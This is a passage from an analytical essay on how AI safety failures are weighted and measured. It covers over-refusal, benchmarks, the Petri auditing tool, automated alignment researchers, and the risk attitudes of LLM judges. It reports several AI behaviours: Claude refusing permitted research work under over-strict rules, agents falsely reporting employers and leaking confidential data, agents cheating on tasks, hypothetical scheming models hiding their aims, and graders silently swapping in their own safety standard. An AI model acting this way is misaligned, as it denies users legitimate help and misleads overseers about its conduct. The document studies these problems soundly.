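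The same paper gives cautious developers some support. Anthropic warns that people can extract harmful information gradually, through questions that may each look harmless. It describes a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a widowed relative a financially secure partner. Anthropic therefore grades whole conversations and fails a model that responds inappropriately at any point. An evaluator that adopts this rule has to count needless refusals as inappropriate too, because otherwise the surest way for a model to pass a long conversation is to refuse at the start.

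Complaints about Claude later that month show how hard it can be to recognise over-refusal. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning research and built a tool to send such work to other models. Anthropic's spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when Claude is in use, though it had limited some research skills during training. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), from iXBT, Arbus suggested that in long tasks Claude sometimes follows its own rules so strictly that it declines things it is allowed to do. Schirano's account is one user's experience, but because he could turn to other models, refusal did him little harm and did not stop the work.

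Some users cannot tell that a safeguard has affected them. For two days in June 2026, Anthropic used hidden measures to weaken Claude Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. iXBT reports that the company estimated the measures affected about 0.03% of traffic. Users saw no warning, so they had no reason to rephrase the question or go elsewhere, the options that are supposed to limit the harm of a refusal. Arbus called the hidden measures a mistake, and Anthropic now shows a message when it blocks such a request.

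Wrongful refusals are easier to count than misses. Under setting A, a random sample of 500 refusals would contain about 495 wrongful ones, so reviewers could estimate the total well. A random sample of 500 answered requests would almost certainly contain none of the five misuses that got through. The harm from a wrongful refusal is much harder to measure, because the company's records end when the user leaves and do not show whether the nurse found the dose elsewhere or guessed. A developer could ask a sample of refused users what they did next, but those who gave up on the product would be the least likely to reply.

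## Ranking which failures matter most

Besides refusing too often or helping with harm, a model can lie to its users, leak private information, flatter people into bad decisions or try to switch off its monitoring. An evaluator who has to give one verdict must choose which failures to test for, give each a severity weight (a number for how much it counts relative to the others), and combine the results. Two evaluators with identical test results can rank two models in opposite orders if they use different weights or combine the scores differently.

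### One set of results, several verdicts

In an invented example, an evaluator gives two models the same tasks and records how often each one deceives the user, gives dangerous help or wrongly refuses. The evaluator considers a deception 10 times as bad as a wrongful refusal but has not decided what weight, w, to give dangerous help.

| Failure | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 10 | 2% | 0.5% |
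| Dangerous help | w | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Wrongful refusal | 1 | 8% | 2% |

The simplest method is to multiply each rate by its weight and add the results, which ranks the models in the same order as a weighted average. For every 100 tasks,

harm from A = (10 × 2) + (w × 0.1) + (1 × 8) = 28 + 0.1w

harm from B = (10 × 0.5) + (w × 0.3) + (1 × 2) = 7 + 0.3w

If w is 50, A scores 33 and B scores 22, so B is safer. If w is 200, A scores 48 and B scores 67, so A is safer. The ranking flips at 105. An evaluator who is sure that dangerous help is at least 150 times as bad as a wrongful refusal can therefore choose A without deciding whether the right figure is 150 or 15,000. An evaluator who thinks it could be anywhere from 50 to 200 should report that the ranking depends on the weight. The flipping point also depends on the other weights, and would rise to 180 if deception counted 20 instead of 10.

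Another method is to score each model by its worst weighted failure. With w at 80, the sums are 36 for A and 31 for B, so B is still safer on average. But A's worst failure is deception, at 20, and B's is dangerous help, at 24, so A ranks as safer under the worst-case rule. This rule prevents a developer from hiding one serious fault behind good results elsewhere. But it ignores every failure except the worst, so A could wrongly refuse 19% of tasks instead of 8% and get the same score.

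An evaluator who uses strict priority goes further, comparing the models on the gravest failure and looking at the others only to break a tie. If dangerous help comes first, A wins, and it would still win if it deceived users in half of all tasks. Dangerous help in effect gets unlimited weight, which appeals to people who think nothing could compensate for a catastrophe. But two measured rates are seldom exactly equal, so the other failures would hardly ever matter. The verdict would also depend on the rarest failure, which is the hardest to measure. In 1,000 tasks, A would give dangerous help once on average and B three times, and B would come out ahead by luck about 9% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably takes nearly 8,000 tasks per model.

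Treating small differences as ties can leave no winner. Suppose models C, D and E have dangerous-help rates of 0.10%, 0.15% and 0.20% and deception rates of 3%, 2% and 1%. If a gap of less than 0.06 percentage points in dangerous help counts as a tie, D beats C and E beats D, because each deceives less. But C beats E, because its dangerous-help rate is lower by 0.10 points, which is too much to count as a tie.

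A fixed ceiling avoids the circle. The evaluator rejects any model whose dangerous-help rate is above the ceiling and compares the rest on a weighted sum. With a ceiling of 0.2%, B fails. With a ceiling of 0.5%, both models pass and the weighted sum determines which ranks higher. I think this is the most workable rule for catastrophic failures, because developers cannot make up for too much dangerous help with fewer refusals, yet they still get credit for reducing dangerous help further once they are below the ceiling. The evaluator must still decide where to set the ceiling, which depends on risk tolerance.

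### The moral questions inside a weight

Any weighted sum allows enough small harms to outweigh a large one. With w at 200, 200 wrongful refusals count as much as one case of dangerous help. Contractualists, who compare people's complaints one at a time, tend to resist this, since no refused user has a complaint nearly as strong as that of someone who dies in an attack. A middle position is that lesser harms can count against a grave one only if they are serious enough themselves. If deceptions qualify and refusals do not, the refusals drop out of the sums and the order flips at 75 instead of 105. But some refusals carry a small chance of grave harm, as when a nurse who is refused an answer guesses a dose, so an evaluator cannot dismiss the whole category as trivial.

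Permanent harm usually deserves more weight than harm people can undo. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again. If people later realise that they underrated a permanent harm, they can no longer repair it. Still, permanent harms should not always take priority. Losing a shopping list for ever is less bad than spending a month in hospital and recovering fully. And people can undo a reversible harm only if someone notices it in time, which is one reason to worry about deception even when the lies themselves do little damage.

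In the example, wrongful refusals and most deceptions hurt the model's users, who can complain or leave. Dangerous help mainly hurts strangers, who get nothing from the product. That is a reason to give their harm extra weight, but a company has a commercial reason to give it less, because strangers are not its customers. Even a moderate reduction can change the recommendation. For example, if someone who would otherwise set w at 200 counts harm to strangers at half the value of harm to users, w falls to 100 and they recommend B instead of A.

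A model might tell a lie that nobody believes, or try to break out of a sealed test environment and fail. Neither act does any damage, but most evaluators would worry about both, mainly because of what the model might do with a better opportunity. That worry belongs in their estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous. If they also raised the severity weight because of it, they would count it twice. People who think deception is wrong even when it is harmless have a separate reason to give it a higher weight. A model that gives a patient the wrong dose by mistake does as much harm as one that does so deliberately, although developers may find the mistake easier to detect and fix.

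### How safety benchmarks count harm

Most safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not grade failures by severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Such a rate counts an insult and a set of weapon instructions as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The rest used their creators' judgment or labels from a language model, or gave no reason. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

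To add up harms, an evaluator needs to know how far apart the severity levels are. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used expert judgment to convert a clinical scale of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the highest level therefore counts as much as ten at level 1, instead of three on the original scale.

The number of people affected can matter more than the failure rate. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, 12.5% of answers from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the trial benchmark's standard. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. These are rough estimates of possible exposure, not counts of observed injuries. The number of users is relevant to a regulator deciding which company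 to inspect first, but not to a parent choosing a chatbot for one child.

Yu and colleagues also show how to express severity in money. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of one benchmark's copyright tests, and they estimate that this rate would cost a medium-sized platform roughly $10,000 a year in legal damages. They assume that about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action. The estimate is a reasonable forecast of the company's costs, but as a measure of harm it would leave out the other 99.8% of infringements, whose victims never receive anything.

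Leaving a failure out of a benchmark gives it a weight of zero. In the review, 81% of the benchmarks tested only for risks that researchers already understood, and just two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. Only about a third included a statement of which risks they left out.

Benchmarks can mislead their users in many other ways, and McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to rank those too in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. Their tool, BenchRisk, grades benchmarks instead of models. It covers 57 possible failures, and experts gave each one a severity between 0 and 1. A failure's risk is its severity times its likelihood, which starts at 1 and falls when a benchmark's creators take precautions. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like may learn to beat it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by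 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24.

The highest severity band, from 0.75 to 1, is for an "immediate irreversible full loss" of a benchmark's usefulness. A maximum of 1 makes sense because a benchmark can't lose more than all of its usefulness. The same maximum would work badly for harm to people, because a catastrophe scored 1 would count only four times as much as a harm scored 0.25, the top of the mildest band.

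In BenchRisk, McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks on five qualities and reported each benchmark's average and lowest scores. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, averaged 51 out of 100, and the public version of the ARC-AGI puzzles averaged 49. But WinoGrande's lowest score was 4 and ARC-AGI's was 9, so ranking by lowest score reverses their order. Publishing both figures takes almost no extra work and shows readers when the choice of rule matters. AILuminate, which shares at least one author with BenchRisk, came first on both measures.

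### Petri's 36 dimensions

An auditing tool can look for many more failures than a single benchmark. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, holds simulated conversations with the model under test. Another model, the judge, scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 default dimensions. These dimensions include failures such as deceiving the user and self-preservation, a catch-all for misaligned behaviour, and a few good qualities such as being "admirable". Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

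Anthropic reports the dimensions separately and calls the defaults "examples rather than recommendations". It expects reasonable people to disagree about what counts as misaligned, and advises researchers to adapt the definitions and check them against transcripts that people have read. This restraint is sensible, but a hurried reader may look only at the catch-all score. That score depends on how much weight the judge model gives a lie relative to an attempt to avoid shutdown, and no one can see the weights it used.

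Averaging all 36 scores would be no better, because some dimensions, such as "concerning" and "disappointing", are highly correlated, and an average would count much of the same behaviour twice. Adding a dimension can also change the scores on others. Anthropic noticed that judge models sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, against their instructions, when it contained something else worth flagging. Adding vaguer dimensions where the judge could record such things sometimes made the misalignment scores more accurate.

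The choice of scenarios implicitly weights the failures being measured. Petri grew from 111 scenarios to 181, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on the "largely arbitrary" proportion of scenarios that could elicit a given behaviour. Suppose a model deceives in half of the scenarios that could elicit deception and in no others. Its overall deception rate is 5.5% if there are 20 such scenarios among the 181, and 16.6% if there are 60. In a combined score, tripling the number of these scenarios has the same effect as tripling the weight on deception. Comparing two models on one dimension is safer, since both are tested on the same scenarios.

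Petri has also produced cases in which good intentions lead to bad outcomes. Some models, acting as autonomous agents in simulated companies, tried to report their employer to outsiders for acts that the documents described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. An evaluator who grades motives might call this public-spirited, while one who grades outcomes would see a false accusation and a leak of confidential information. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current systems because they often misunderstand what they have seen.

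### Ten failures as a target

A list of failures has more influence when developers train models against it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train such failures out of other models. The work, which Anthropic published in August, covered ten failures:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests
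- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small open model. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps would score zero instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. The agents therefore had to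 improve the model's score on every benchmark. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, they closed 85% on average across several runs, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. In total, 28 researchers took part, with up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents did not know about, for all ten failures, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a reported method.

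These are strong results for the ten failures on the list. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the ten because researchers had studied them widely and a deployed model might plausibly exhibit them. Neither criterion concerns how much harm a failure does. The choice suited an experiment that needed reliable benchmarks, but it left out failures that researchers could not yet measure. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that the study did not cover political bias, which *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had targeted with another automated agent in March.

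In a further experiment, agents spent a week training each of two larger models against ten failures at once. Only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty clearly carried over from the original list. The new ones covered areas including child safety, self-harm, emotional reliance and "harmful uplift", meaning help with doing harm. The score weighted all ten equally. If a method improved on all ten, doubling its progress on either sycophancy or child safety would have raised its total by about 7%.

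Chen and colleagues rejected any version of the model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original, so the agents could not win by making the model refuse more. The table compares the best accepted version of the 32-billion-parameter model with the highest-scoring rejected one. Higher numbers are better in every row except the last.

| Measure | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring rejected version |
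|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 21.61 | 48.02 |
| Harmful uplift, gap closed | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Self-harm, gap closed | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Deception, gap closed | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety, gap closed | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Sexual content, gap closed | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Over-refusal, from 1 (best) to 10 | 1.05 | 1.87 |

The rejected version did better on nine of the ten failures. Its over-refusal score is what a model would get if about one conversation in ten received the worst mark and the rest received the best. The rule therefore put avoiding extra refusals ahead of every safety gain, however large. That was a good rule for testing whether agents could make models safer without simply making them refuse more. A developer deciding which version to release might reasonably prefer the rejected one, at least for a product that children use, though that version made slightly less progress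 on child safety.

Equal weights also allowed the agents to win acceptance for a version in which harmful uplift improved less than any other failure, although it is the one on the list most likely to lead to mass deaths. Harmful uplift also got worse more often than any other failure, in 135 of the 340 versions the agents submitted for this model. A separate rule rejected versions in which any failure became significantly worse, but it applied only twice. An evaluator who gave harmful uplift ten times the weight of sexual content might have chosen a different winner, and the agents would have spent the week looking for different methods.

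Success on the list also depends on how narrowly each failure is defined. The deception benchmarks tested whether a model would say something it knew to be false when pressured. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a different mechanism, and they chose a hidden benchmark that also tests lying under pressure, but in a new setting. When agents could train against only one prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Using several benchmarks made the improvements more general, but only within the failure those benchmarks measured.

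One experiment came closer to the plan in which Agent N aligns Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent was trying to improve Petri scores, and the final result was also measured with Petri, so this is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar measures. Chen and colleagues did not test for a hidden long-term objective or check whether any of their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A scheming model could stop flattering users, admit uncertainty and resist pressure to lie while waiting for a chance to act, so improvement in the ten scores is little reason for an evaluator to lower its estimate of the probability of scheming.

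## The risk attitudes and harm weights that AI judges show today

An AI evaluator given no decision threshold or severity weights judges by the leanings it got from training. Researchers have begun to measure these leanings, but most experiments on risk attitude use bets, investments or medical cases instead of safety reports. The most direct evidence on harm weights comes from changing the definition of "unsafe" and counting how many verdicts change.

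### Seeing danger and accepting it

A model that approves a dangerous system may have underestimated the danger, or recognised it and judged it acceptable. To tell these apart, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) collected danger ratings as well as decisions. It compared 100 people with six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max.

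Each person and model did three tasks. In the drone task, they steered a drone past obstacles in a hidden wind, then rated how dangerous the conditions had been from 0 to 100. Correcting for the wind counted as cautious, and pressing on towards the goal counted as bold. In the medical task, they rated a simulated patient's risk and assigned one of five levels of emergency priority. In the financial task, they rated the risk in a simulated market and divided money among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

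Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). For each model and task, they fitted a curve that predicts the decision at every danger rating, and they used the curve's average height as their measure of risk attitude. A model with an average of 2 acts more cautiously than one with an average of 3 when both report the same danger.

They also gave each model the same situations 30 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, to test how consistently it responded. The table averages the results over the three tasks. Variation is the standard deviation of the danger ratings as a percentage of their mean, and agreement is how often a model made its most common decision when its ratings were similar.

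| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Agreement in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-Max's results show why it helps to measure danger estimates and decision thresholds separately. Its ratings of the same drone conditions varied by 52%, but it acted on similar ratings the same way every time. An evaluator like this would need help estimating danger, but its threshold could stay the same if people found it acceptable. Grok 4 had the opposite problem in the medical task, where it made its most common decision only 66% of the time.

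Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues excluded Grok after seeing the results, so the perfect agreement they report covers only the other five models. Even so, this agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the orders were random, the probability of finding five of the six models in the same order in all three tasks would be at most 6/120², or 1 in 2,400. But testing Grok only on patients would have led to a badly wrong prediction of how it flies a drone.

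However, the order may be stable because some models consistently give higher ratings, rather than because their attitudes to risk are stable. Suppose two models face the same market and both put 30% of their money into volatile assets, but one rates the danger at 80 and the other at 40. The first looks bolder because it takes the same risk despite rating it higher. But it may simply use bigger numbers, which would make it look bold in every task. Comparing the ratings with the real chance of a crash or a loss would help to rule this out. Sun and colleagues collected factual estimates, such as wind strength, but did not analyse them.

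The models' attitudes to risk also varied little, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human approval averages out people's differences, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after such training. Sample size also explains some of the difference. If attitudes follow a bell curve and models vary as much as people, six models will typically span only about half the range of 100 people. If models really do vary less, a developer that asks several of them for second opinions will get a narrower range of risk attitudes than it would from the same number of people.

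### Choosing investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return might vary. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first. For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the internal score that the model gave each letter. For the five commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly asked the same questions repeatedly and counted the answers.

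They assumed that a model values an investment at

μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and β is the model's risk aversion. A positive β means that the model will give up some return to reduce its risk. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B, from the French company Mistral.

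For example, suppose a model can choose a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% or a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier investment is better only if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. By this formula, Qwen3-8B would choose the riskier investment, as would Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a β of about 0.005. Ministral would choose the safer one, as would GPT-4o, with a β of about 0.007. If an investor delegated the choice without mentioning risk, the portfolio would therefore depend on which model made it.

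The models passed the simplest tests of rationality. When one investment had a higher return and less risk than another, every model preferred it. If a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 86% of the time.

But the models' choices also depended on how the options were labeled and ordered, which should not have mattered. When the two investments were identical, several models put nearly all their probability on one letter. The same bias affected choices between different investments. Buchanan and Foster showed the open-weight models each pair twice, with the options in opposite positions. Position never decided the choice when one option was clearly better, but it decided 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk, and 42% when the two options were about equally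 good by the fitted formula. Release decisions near a threshold are also close calls, so an evaluator with this bias could change its recommendation depending on whether "withhold" or "release" was listed first.

Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed how every model compared the original two, though it should not have. The average score of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, corresponds to about a fifteenfold change in the odds between the original options. Someone preparing a decision for such an evaluator might bias the result, even by accident, by including an option that nobody would choose.

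Rewording the question changed some estimates of β more than switching models did. Buchanan and Foster tried two other versions of the prompt on the open-weight models, one that listed the figures compactly and one that used slightly different sentences.

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
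| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

With the original wording, the smaller Llama model was the second most cautious of the seven, but with the compact list it was almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4 hardly changed. All the estimates stayed above zero, so the finding that these models are risk-averse is more robust to rewording than any claim about how risk-averse a particular model is. Buchanan and Foster did not report this check for the commercial models.

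AI evaluators usually reason at length before giving a verdict, so single-letter answers may predict those verdicts poorly. In a small further test, four of the open-weight models explained their reasoning before answering. Ministral became less risk-averse (β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0065), while Gemma 2 became more risk-averse (β rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097). All four became more biased towards one answer position, so reasoning first did not make them less sensitive to how the question was laid out. These models are small, and the best current models may behave differently.

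### Playing a role

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models can imitate people's attitudes to risk. It used surveys of 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, who had chosen between lotteries, such as a sure payment of 8 or an equal chance of 0.5 or 20. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models, each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, and asked the models to answer as that person.

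Both models chose more cautiously than the people they were imitating, though o1-mini's choices were closer to theirs. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the imitations were less accurate in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to most respondents' everyday language.

This may be further evidence that models are risk-averse, but two features of the study could also explain it. The models were instructed to consider the potential risks carefully, which may have encouraged caution. They also had very little information about each person. If 60% of people with a given profile choose the safe payment, a model that always gives the most likely answer will choose it for all of them, and the simulated group will look more cautious than the real one. If either feature explains the result, the result isn't evidence of what the models would choose for themselves.

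Giving a model a role can also completely change its apparent attitude to risk. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open-weight models a 13-question test that financial planners use to assess clients' risk tolerance. In one question, a game show contestant can take $1,000 in cash, which scores 1 point, or choose a gamble. The riskiest gamble, a 5% chance of $100,000, scores 4. With neutral instructions, all six models scored between 22.7 and 27.8, which counts as average on the test.

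Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with neutral instructions, 44.6 when the prompt encouraged risk-taking and 15.9 when it encouraged caution. These prompts moved it from average to the "high" and "low" categories without any training. The scores of a version of Qwen built for mathematics varied much less, between 25.0 and 33.3. So a "stable" attitude, as Sun and colleagues use the term, means that the model behaves similarly under similar instructions. A developer could still make its evaluator more tolerant of risk by adding a few words to the prompt, so anyone who relies on the verdict needs to see the prompt too.

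A single risk score may also describe a model poorly. Wang and colleagues had the models choose between random pairs of lotteries, then found the standard economic formula that best predicted each model's choices. The best formula predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices, but only 60% of those made by a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Random guessing would get about 50% right. Any fitting program will produce a number for the DeepSeek model's risk aversion, but that number is little help in predicting what the model will choose next.

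### Training a risk attitude

Developers can make a more lasting change to a model's risk attitude by training it. Wang and colleagues report that further training gave steadier results than instructions or worked examples in the prompt. Such training could be useful for an evaluator whose owner has already decided how cautious it should be.

Buchanan and Foster tried to set β to exact values. They trained one copy of the smaller Llama model to have a β of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another to have a β of 0.0045. On investments that did not appear in training, the copies' estimated βs were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report put both targets outside. The misses are small in practice, at 13% and 1.3%. Training also nearly eliminated the model's preference for one letter when the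 investments were identical.

That experiment trained and tested the model on the same kind of question. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted an attitude that would carry over to unfamiliar decisions. They were interested in AI systems that people could pay to cooperate instead of rebelling. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and put them in a teacher model's prompt. They then trained a second copy of the model to respond as the teacher would, but without the description in its prompt. The training situations were open-ended, and none offered a choice between bets with numerical probabilities.

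The target was a specific degree of risk aversion. The model should value an amount of money x at

−e^(−0.01x)

with x in dollars. An equal chance of $100 or nothing is then worth about $38, so the model should prefer a sure $40. It should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5, because by this formula the gamble is worth about $138. A larger prize would hardly make it more attractive. With a one in four chance of getting nothing, even an infinite prize is worth no more than 100 × ln 4, or about $139.

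This attitude is reasonable for small sums but becomes extreme for large ones. In one test question, a model chooses between two bets. The first has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise gains $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of the same loss and otherwise gains $890,000. The target choice is the first bet. It gains $14,280 on average, yet under the formula it is about as bad as losing $69,800 for certain. A developer that tested its model only on bets of around $100 would not see this problem.

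Dhoot and colleagues trained two Gemma and two Qwen models with 12 versions of the description. On the standard menus of bets, the Gemma models came close to matching their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. The researchers also tested the models with the decision hidden inside a longer task, with the probabilities replaced by words such as "likely", and with the model having to act through a software tool. On these altered tests of risk aversion, the best version of each Qwen model made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, while copies trained directly on menus of bets did so between 46% and 57% of the time. Choosing the best of 12 versions somewhat overstates how well the method works, but the gap is large. With the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

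Describing the model as a particular kind of agent was more effective than giving it procedures to follow, and adding more worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the description. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed.

As a side effect of the training, all four models showed a stronger preference for short-term rewards on a questionnaire. That could be a problem in an evaluator that must decide whether another week of testing is worthwhile, though nobody has tested whether the answers predict such decisions. The training was also imprecise, leaving the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question that tested for the exact degree of risk aversion. In the Gemma models, the new attitude carried over strongly from money to computing time, but only weakly to lives saved and to other people's money. The weak transfer is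 a concern that outweighs the strong transfer to computing time, because an evaluator's mistakes would mostly harm other people or lose their money.

### Graders that keep their own definition of unsafe

Someone who disagrees with a grader's harm weights can write different ones into its instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether graders follow such instructions. They gave prompts labelled by human annotators to 13 models, including three built specifically for safety grading. The main set contained 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and two others contained 194 English prompts about recent slang and events and 1,000 prompts from a public benchmark.

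The graders first used an ordinary safety policy with five categories of harm. Alloula and colleagues then wrote two altered versions. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a listed danger unsafe, so even asking where to find help with self-harm would fail. These changes amount to setting some severity weights to zero and giving weight to content that previously had none.

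In the multilingual set, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under the new policies, but the graders changed only about 5% on average. That 5% includes any changes in the wrong direction, so the graders missed at least two-thirds of the changes they should have made. A company that graded 1,000 replies with its own policy could get at least 100 verdicts that followed the grader's original safety standard instead of the company's.

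The graders were about as accurate without the ordinary policy as with it, because it matched what they had already learned. A grader can therefore agree closely with human labels while making little use of its instructions, and tests with the ordinary policy would not reveal this. To detect it, a developer has to change the policy so that it conflicts with what the grader has learned, then check whether the verdicts that should change actually change.

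A further experiment suggests that the graders understood the new policies. Alloula and colleagues removed every mention of safety and asked the graders to sort the same prompts into class 1 and class 2, using the same definitions. The graders then made more than twice as many changes as before, though still too few. The word "unsafe" seems to make them revert to a boundary they learned in training.

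The researchers also tried an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most graders sorted a set of sports prompts perfectly. But when the prompts were about real dangers, which this policy permitted, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% wrong. Llama Guard and Nemotron, both built for safety grading, also did poorly.

This resistance to new definitions of safety has some value, because a grader that accepts any definition will also accept one from a developer who wants a good score or an attacker who has slipped text into its prompt. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge this danger. But a grader that replaces its instructions without saying so misleads the people who wrote them, because they will read its score as a measure of their policy. It would be better for a grader to apply the policy and add a separate warning when it judges a permitted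 reply to be dangerous.

Graders applied facts that were new to them more readily than they adopted new standards. Explaining unfamiliar slang raised their scores on the English prompts by about 10%, on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual set did not consistently help, probably because most of the models could already interpret them. Graders that followed one new policy better also tended to follow the other better, but they were not reliably more accurate. A developer therefore cannot assume that an accurate grader will follow instructions about harm.

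These results also suggest that graders disagree partly because each applies its own boundary. The two graders that Al Hasan and Biswas used correlated almost perfectly on refusals, but for one model, one grader found ten times as many harmful answers as the other. If their boundaries differ, giving both graders the same instructions may do little to bring their counts together.

### Reading exchange rates from choices

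A safe-or-unsafe verdict doesn't show how much worse an AI judge considers one failure than another. One way to measure this is to make the judge choose between failures. For example, a researcher could ask whether it would rather accept one more dangerous answer or n more wrongful refusals, and increase n until its choice changes. If it changes at 200, the judge is treating a dangerous answer as about 200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

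The method depends on choices near the point where the evaluator is undecided, and Buchanan and Foster found that the order of the options had the most influence there. Suppose the evaluator changes its choice at 50 when the dangerous answer comes first and at 400 when it comes second. In the earlier comparison of models A and B, the ranking flipped when dangerous help counted 105 times as much as a refusal, so the order would determine which model the evaluator rated safer. Averaging the two thresholds would remove this effect, but it would also hide that the evaluator's choices between 50 and 400 depend on the order.

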